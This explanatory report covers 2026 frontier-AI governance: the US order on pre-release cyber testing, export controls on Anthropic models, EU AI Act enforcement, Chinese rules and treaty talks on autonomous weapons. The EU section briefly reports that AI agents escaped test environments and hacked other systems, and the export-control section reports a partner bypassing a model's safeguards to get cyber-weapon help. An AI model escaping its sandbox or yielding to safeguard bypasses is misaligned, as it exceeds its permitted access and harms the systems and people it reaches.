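A government that tests a model before release can warn defenders and ask for better safeguards while the developer still controls access. President Biden ordered companies to report on the safety of their most powerful models, but President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. After the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials, Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that revived part of the idea in voluntary form.

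The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

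It also includes measures to help defenders. A new clearinghouse coordinates efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes, and officials are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defence. For organisations that are slow to install fixes, these measures may matter as much as the testing.

The testing has large gaps. The order defines covered models by their cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology. Thirty days would also be too short for a realistic laboratory trial like the one on novices, which ran for eight weeks. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the administration has exempted open-weight models from American companies. The exemption protects American competitors to Chinese open models, but the safeguards on open-weight models are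 the easiest to remove.

### How Washington withdrew two models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this step unprecedented.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The department requires a licence before any foreign national can use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic shuts off both models for everyone |
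| 26 June | OpenAI limits its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request |
| By 27 June | The department allows approved organisations and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts its remaining controls on the two models |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
| Early August | The administration reportedly completes its testing framework but does not publish it |

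The department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. This one covered foreign nationals inside the United States because American law treats giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic had to cut off Americans too because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

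The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the models were. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and get help making a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An unnamed official accused the company of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that the tester had found only minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

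If Anthropic is right, the order did little to reduce misuse, because attackers could have used a competitor's model. If Sacks is right, there was good reason to act quickly. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, since the technical facts were still unclear when the department acted. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts, which makes its motives harder to judge.

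The legal basis is uncertain as well. Suppose someone in Brazil asks Claude for computer code. The model's weights stay on a server in the United States, and only the answer crosses the border. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether the company has exported anything. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits the weights most clearly, but a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might be needed to fix the problem. It would not affect ordinary users. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover foreign remote access to controlled technology, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it.

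### Voluntary testing or a hidden licence?

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the June events made the testing framework voluntary in name only. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 just after seeing the government force models from its competitor Anthropic off the market. The centre, a liberal research group, accepts that that action may have been legitimate, but objects that a president could use an unpublished process to reward political allies or punish critics. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) points out that nobody outside the process knew exactly which models the framework covered, or whether companies could still share them with foreign governments.

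According to Just Security, an openly compulsory permit system would need authority from Congress, and courts would quickly block one without it. Licensing the publication of model weights might also restrict free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends designing any licensing system as if they might.

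Proposals for a better system overlap in part. Shortly before the June order against Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside testing found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to public disclosure and court review. Either approach would let the government act quickly but require it to give reasons.

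### Duties on developers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. It presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model, including by simulating attacks on it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the model's weights.

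A threshold based on computing power is easy to check but only a rough guide to danger. Many biological design tools need far less computing power than the threshold and are too specialized to count as general-purpose models. A small company could therefore release a tool that helps redesign a virus without taking on any of these duties.

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. SIPRI points out that the code is voluntary and that breaking it carries no fine, reportedly because methods for assessing these risks were still immature. But the duties in the Act are compulsory, so a company that rejects the code has to show compliance another way.

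Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Such a fine could outweigh the profit from skipping tests, but only if companies expect the Commission to use its powers.

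The first cases may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. These were accidents rather than misuse, but the investigations would show how the Commission interprets the Act. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption protects such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

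The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells a model to civilians must still meet its duties for that model, but an army that builds the same model into a targeting system does not have to follow the Act, and neither does an intelligence agency that uses it to search phone records. The exemption lets national governments keep control of their own security, but it also means the Act does not cover some of the most powerful users.

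### China's rules

China checks AI services before the public can use them, mainly to control their output. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. It must also prevent output that threatens state power, promotes terrorism or spreads certain false information. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video.

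These rules could make a public chatbot less useful to a fraudster or propagandist. But they do not cover AI that a company or research institute develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, and they appear to do little about the misuse of Chinese open-weight models abroad. They also do not restrain the government, which has used AI to track and harass its critics.

The James Madison Institute, an American advocacy group, warns that reviewing models before release could give the White House the kind of leverage Beijing has, because a company that needs approval may make concessions to get it. The comparison is a fair warning about unpublished rules but a weaker argument against all testing, since a government can check whether a model helps with cyberattacks without having any say over the political slant of its answers.

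### DNA orders and foreign open-weight models

Screening DNA orders could stop a dangerous project whichever AI model the person used. A supplier can check both the sequence and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. The main weakness, apart from the risk that someone will use AI to disguise a sequence, is that a buyer can look for a supplier that does not screen. A buyer could also split an order between several suppliers or make short pieces of DNA on a benchtop machine.

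The United States has tied screening to research funding. A 2024 federal framework required researchers with government grants to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, Trump's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework and add ways to enforce it. The deadline passed that August without a new version. This approach reaches many universities, but a private buyer who takes no federal money can ignore it. A law that applied to every supplier would cover such buyers within the country, but not abroad.

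Limits on foreign open-weight models address the separate risks that a model's maker could build in hidden flaws or that users could come to depend on a rival country. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They warned that removing the models later would take years.

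A narrow ban of this kind is practical because a government can inspect its own contractors. It may still be hard to tell which model a product uses if a company has retrained and renamed the model. The ban also would not stop criminals from using the same models.

### Who is responsible for civilian AI turned hostile?

Suppose a company in one country sells tracking software for camera drones, a trader in another resells it, and an armed group in a third uses it to attack a town. The UN's Global Digital Compact leaves out military uses of AI, and the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) would probably cover only the finished drone. Export officials may be able to act, but only if the software is on their control list.

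National governments also divide this work. According to SIPRI, economy ministries usually promote responsible AI, while separate agencies deal with cyberattacks, election interference and weapons. These bodies may duplicate each other's work or fail to share what they know. A developer that discovers a problem involving both cyber and biological risks might have to contact several offices.

The newest UN bodies only partly fill the gap. In August 2025, the General Assembly established a scientific panel to assess evidence about AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others can discuss AI. Both deal with AI outside the military domain, so they can consider a criminal's use of a chatbot, but a consumer drone that an army has converted doesn't fit clearly into either the civilian or the military category. The panel also doesn't make rules. SIPRI's 2026 yearbook describes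 separate General Assembly exchanges about AI's effects on peace and security, but those concern military AI.

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, has a code of conduct that addresses misuse more directly. Developers who follow it assess risks before and after release, look for patterns of misuse, share information about incidents, secure their systems and help people recognise AI-generated content. The code is voluntary and very general. For example, it does not specify how to test whether a model helps with a biological weapon, or what result should stop a release.

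Political support for closer cooperation has also weakened. The Trump administration has shown little interest in international oversight of AI. Several European governments became less worried about turning civilian technology into weapons after seeing Ukraine defend itself with modified commercial products. Germany began to reconsider clauses that keep some universities out of military research, and the European Commission proposed opening its research programme to dual-use projects from 2028.

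### What SIPRI recommends

SIPRI concentrates on steps that do not require a new treaty. It recommends that states encourage universities to teach responsible innovation, fund independent testing of AI models, and help smaller companies assess misuse. Public testing centres could serve companies that cannot afford their own biologists or security experts, and would give governments advice independent of the companies they regulate.

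It also recommends that international organisations share testing methods and pool resources for countries without their own experts. The UN scientific panel could discuss peace and security at every meeting. UNODA could set up a joint working group covering the treaties on chemical, biological, nuclear and certain conventional weapons. The group could examine an AI agent that helps with both chemistry and drone software, which no single treaty body is well placed to do.

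These proposals are useful and fairly cheap, but they do not fully address the problem SIPRI identifies. Better education and testing would help companies that want to be careful. A company that can earn more by skipping the tests would still have a reason to do so, unless a government required the tests and fined it for skipping them. The EU now has the power to do this, but it cannot set rules for models that companies release only outside the EU.

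## What rules on autonomous weapons have states agreed?

States have not agreed any binding rules specifically for autonomous weapons. They agree that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to these weapons, and in September 2026 they accepted a set of non-binding "elements" that explain part of what the law requires. In November they gave themselves two more years to work out an instrument, but did not decide whether it will be a treaty.

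### What the September report contains

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) met formally for 30 days over three years before adopting its report. The official date is 4 September, but the Chair stopped the clock that evening, and Human Rights Watch reports that delegates finished in the early hours of the 5th. A week later, the Chair summarised the result for other diplomats at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The table combines his account with what delegations and Human Rights Watch reported.

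| Subject | What the report includes | What it omits or leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful weapons | Restrictions on autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL | A ban on any further type, such as weapons that target people |
| Human role | Control and human judgement, which people may exercise directly or indirectly | Practical guidance on how to apply them |
| Legal review | Reviews of whether a weapon is lawful | When a modified weapon needs another review |
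| Risk and testing | Measures to reduce risk, and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects | Technical standards for tests; the words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability" |
| Accountability | Measures to keep people responsible | How to apply these measures in practice |

Several paragraphs of the report use the word "must", but it is not a treaty and creates no new obligations. Just before the adoption, Turkey said it takes each "must" to reflect only the obligations a state already has, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires states to review new weapons, so on its reading the paragraph on reviews adds nothing to its obligations.

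The restriction on unlawful weapons also adds little. The group reached a similar conclusion in 2023, agreeing that autonomous weapons must not be used if they are incapable of complying with IHL. Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) called that formula circular. The formula also excludes very few weapons, because almost any weapon can be lawful somewhere. A drone that attacks every vehicle it sees would be unlawful in a city but might be lawful over a stretch of desert containing only an enemy tank column.

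Peru's delegate welcomed the draft's recognition that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, according to the United Nations. States had already endorsed this principle in 2019, but applying it is harder. If an autonomous drone hits an ambulance, one officer may have chosen the area and another the type of target, while an engineer may have approved the software after a weak test. Each could have acted reasonably on the information they had. France listed the practical side of accountability among the subjects that still need work.

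### Control and human judgement

The most important element is the requirement for control and human judgement. Earlier wording put "human" before both nouns. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred that version but accepted the new order because the text makes clear that people exercise the control. Without that clarification, a state could have argued that software that keeps a drone inside a set area counts as the required control.

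People can meet the requirement without watching the weapon all the time. Italy's delegate said that control can be indirect, and Turkey said that nobody has to exercise constant, direct control at every phase. An officer could therefore exercise control mainly before launch, by limiting what the weapon may do. The group's 2023 report recommended that states restrict, where necessary, the types of target and the operation's duration, area and scale.

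Suppose an officer sends a drone to find and destroy tanks. If it searches a square five kilometres on each side for 20 minutes, the officer can check recent images for civilians and expect little to change during the search. If it searches a square 50 kilometres on each side for six hours, the area is 100 times as large, and refugees or ambulances may arrive long after the check. The officer's judgement is then much less reliable, even though the software is the same. Limits on time and area work partly because they do not depend on how capable the software is.

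A related limit seems to have been removed at the end. On the final afternoon, Turkey commented on a paragraph about the mission parameters that a person sets, such as the search area. A week later, France listed limits on a system's ability to change those parameters among the elements missing from the report. This is a serious gap because a drone that can widen its own search area could undo the officer's planning.

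### What the final negotiations removed

According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes to provisions that had wide support. The final version dropped references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons. It also refers only to international humanitarian law (IHL) rather than to all international law. This matters for police forces because most of their work is governed by human rights law, not IHL.

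According to a United Nations transcript, Mexico had argued that predictability, explainability and traceability would provide a basis for human control and accountability. Losing "predictability" may make little difference, since nobody can understand the expected effects of a weapon that behaves unpredictably. Losing "traceability" probably matters more, because an officer who fully understood a drone before launch could still be unable to show an investigator afterwards why it struck a particular truck.

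Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced some of these changes at the last minute, and said the result fell well below expectations. But the delegate also called the common understanding "no minor feat", and Human Rights Watch considers the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, counted more than 70, including 66 CCW parties. Human Rights Watch put the total at 76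 that September, including 70 of the 128 parties.

The CCW works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision even if 70 of the 128 parties support it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the best public account of how this affected the wording. Løvold writes for the newsletter of an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, and the talks he describes were held partly in private.

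| Time | Proposed wording | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A clear majority supported this |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | The action and the legal status were both in doubt |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law | New rules would follow only "where appropriate" |
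| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The word "protocol" had gone |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Nothing indicated whether the instrument would be binding |
| About 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone |

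The conference adopted the last version shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Russia had reportedly objected to the word "negotiate", and diplomats heard in the corridors that its delegation had no instructions to agree to any negotiations.

A mandate to "elaborate" a text can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, sponsored by Russia, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that process produced one. Dropping the word "protocol" matters more, because states can now spend two years on a text and then declare it voluntary. The new mandate goes a little further than the old one, which covered only "elements" of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged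 that the glass could be half empty, the Associated Press reports.

### Why states disagree

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Austria argued that without common rules each country will interpret the law differently, and that more discussion without a clear aim will not settle the remaining disputes. South Africa added that it would be hard to justify going back to the same kind of discussion after more than a decade of talks. Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments.

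Russia holds that existing law already covers these weapons. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and wanted each state to decide how people should control them. Russia is right that an unlawful attack remains unlawful when software carries it out. But the law requires an attacker to take all feasible precautions, and states can reasonably disagree about what is feasible for a weapon that chooses its target hours after launch. If each state also decides for itself what counts as control, the agreed requirement will be hard to enforce.

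The United States has long preferred a voluntary text, and proposed a non-binding code of conduct in 2021. In September 2026 it asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings, smaller groups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. Its delegate pointed to unfinished work, such as deciding when a modified weapon needs another review. Negotiators who write detailed rules too early may get them wrong, but states could do this work while negotiating a treaty. The unfinished work is therefore a fair reason to delay detailed rules, and a weaker one to refuse a treaty as the goal.

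China welcomed the September report and supported developing rules within the CCW, but asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. It has previously supported banning only weapons that fit its own very narrow definition of "unacceptable". Such a ban would place few limits on China. India wanted more time for discussion, and warned against stigmatising the technology or hindering its peaceful use.

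No state has to join a CCW protocol, but a protocol could still put pressure on states that stay out. Allies and suppliers might refuse to help them with weapons that most countries had banned, and courts might eventually treat the rules as evidence of customary law, which can bind states that never signed. The consensus rule lets opponents avoid this pressure by blocking a protocol instead of just staying out of it.

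### Should states ban autonomous weapons that target people?

The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The treaty would limit all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks and warships. A farmhouse that soldiers occupy is a military objective only because of its use, so an autonomous weapon could not attack it. On 3 December, after the conference had failed to agree on a ban, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for one.

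The ethical argument is that a machine should not decide whether a person dies. The practical argument is that a camera that recognises a uniform and a weapon could still misjudge whether the law protects the person. A tank looks much the same whoever is inside it, but a person's legal protection often depends on what they are doing or intend to do. A farmer may carry a rifle, and a soldier becomes protected when wounded or trying to surrender.

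The best reply is that autonomous weapons should be compared with frightened, tired soldiers, who also shoot civilians and people trying to surrender. A machine can hold fire at no risk to itself. In a trench system that civilians left months ago, a well-tested weapon confined to a small area might kill fewer people unlawfully than an artillery barrage. A complete ban would prohibit that weapon even if evidence showed it was safer.

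This reply would be strong if such evidence existed, but there is no public record of an autonomous weapon reliably recognising surrender in combat. Limiting the weapons to trench systems without civilians would also leave the wounded at risk. The case for a ban is therefore stronger now than it might be in future, and a treaty could let states review the ban later. A ban would still leave a gap, because a drone could attack a vehicle and kill everyone in it without "targeting" a person.

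### Routes outside the CCW

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single country can block a resolution. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A second passed a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. The resolutions are not binding, but few states opposed them.

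The Assembly also discusses military AI more broadly. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States supported a resolution on the subject in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The United States objected that the 2025 resolution, which provided for a three-day exchange of views in 2026, could lead towards a global governance system. SIPRI (2025) had warned that states might miss the chance to connect this discussion with the one on autonomous weapons. The connection matters because decision-support software mostly falls outside the CCW talks.

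A third forum is the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. The summits produce voluntary declarations, the first of which both the United States and China endorsed. The third summit was postponed from September 2025 to February 2026, according to SIPRI. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration there, and that the United States and China did not.

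The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* argues that the summits can still help smaller countries develop expertise and shared practices, whether or not the great powers take part. This seems realistic, because a country about to buy its first AI-enabled drones may benefit more from a good testing procedure than from another declaration. Neither would restrain the largest producers, however.

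Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW had failed to ban either. Another option is a vote in the UN General Assembly. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, and a few days later the Assembly adopted the same text by a large majority. China joined that treaty in 2020, which shows that a major power can still join a treaty years after it was adopted by vote.

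South Africa and South Korea nevertheless want to keep the talks in the CCW, because the main military powers are there and competing sets of rules could cause confusion. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared Russia. A strict treaty without the main producers would mostly bind countries that are unlikely to build autonomous weapons. It could still make these weapons harder to export and use openly, as the mine ban did for mines.

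Panama raised the option of a special conference on a new protocol under Article 8 of the CCW. A majority of the parties can require one, and the 70 supporters would be just enough. But the conference would probably also work by consensus, so the supporters could start negotiations but might be unable to finish them.

### Armed civilian drones and non-state groups

IHL already binds armed groups as well as governments once the fighting is intense enough, and the group organised enough, for the law to recognise an armed conflict. The group's fighters may not attack civilians or cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions. These rules bound the Islamic State when it used converted drones in Mosul, just as they bound the Iraqi army. Fighters who deliberately attack civilians commit war crimes, whatever equipment they use.

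A new protocol would not automatically apply to these groups. In 2001 the parties extended the CCW to civil wars, but they allowed later protocols to have a different scope. Negotiators therefore need to include civil wars explicitly to avoid doubt. Even then, the protocol would not cover a criminal who attacks a rival in peacetime, which is a matter for ordinary criminal law. It would also not cover most drones armed groups use today, because a person flies them to the target.

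Few armed groups will obey a treaty simply because governments signed it, but some do accept rules. The organisation Geneva Call has persuaded dozens of them to sign commitments against anti-personnel mines, often because the groups wanted support from local people or recognition abroad. A similar commitment on autonomous drones is possible, but a group that targets civilians on purpose would have no reason to make one.

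States have more direct power over the people who supply such groups. Since 2001 the UN Security Council has required every state to eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists, and a 2017 resolution condemned the flow of drones and drone parts to groups such as the Islamic State. A state also must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to harm another state. The CCW's protocol on mines goes further by requiring each party to prevent and punish violations by anyone under its jurisdiction, with criminal penalties for people who wilfully kill civilians in breach of its rules.

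A protocol on autonomous weapons could copy that clause. A government would then have to act against someone who fitted target-hunting software to camera drones for a militia. The September text is a poor start because it leaves out the references to design and development, which would have been the most relevant to civilian companies. A programmer who publishes tracking software never plans an attack, so rules that deal only with use in armed conflict will rarely apply to them.

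### What could inspectors check?

Inspectors can count missiles or take samples at a chemical plant, but they usually cannot tell from the outside whether a weapon is autonomous. Two drones may have identical hardware, including the same camera and computer, but one may wait for a person to mark a target while the other chooses its own. A software update could turn the first into the second after the inspectors leave. Reading the code would help, but Turkey has recorded its view that the September report does not require states to share source code or training data.

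Some evidence would remain. A drone would be suspicious if it had a much more powerful computer than it needs for navigation, or a camera but no radio link. Neither would be proof, because a person may have marked the target before launch. Investigators can also examine wreckage and captured drones, which may still hold their software, though this works best for weapons that have already been used.

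In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking the operator's decision instead of the machine. Each state would keep a secure record of what the operator saw and ordered. It would compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, and give only the hash to an international body. If someone later questioned an attack, the state could release the record and the body could confirm that it matched the hash.

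The record would show the mark, the lost signal and the strike 18 seconds later for the drone whose operator marks a vehicle before a jammer cuts the link. The mark would be missing if a drone had chosen its own target. But a hash proves only that nobody changed the record after depositing it. A state could submit a false record or leave an attack out, and an armed group with a modified camera drone would keep no records.

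A treaty can be useful even if verification is weak. The mine ban relies mainly on states' own reports, and it still led many of them to destroy their stockpiles. But violations of that ban are easier to detect because mines stay in the ground, where people can find them. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while it was a member. A rule against targeting people would also be hard to verify, though a strike on a crowd would leave witnesses. A limit on how long a drone can search would be even harder to verify, because nobody on the ground may know when it took off.
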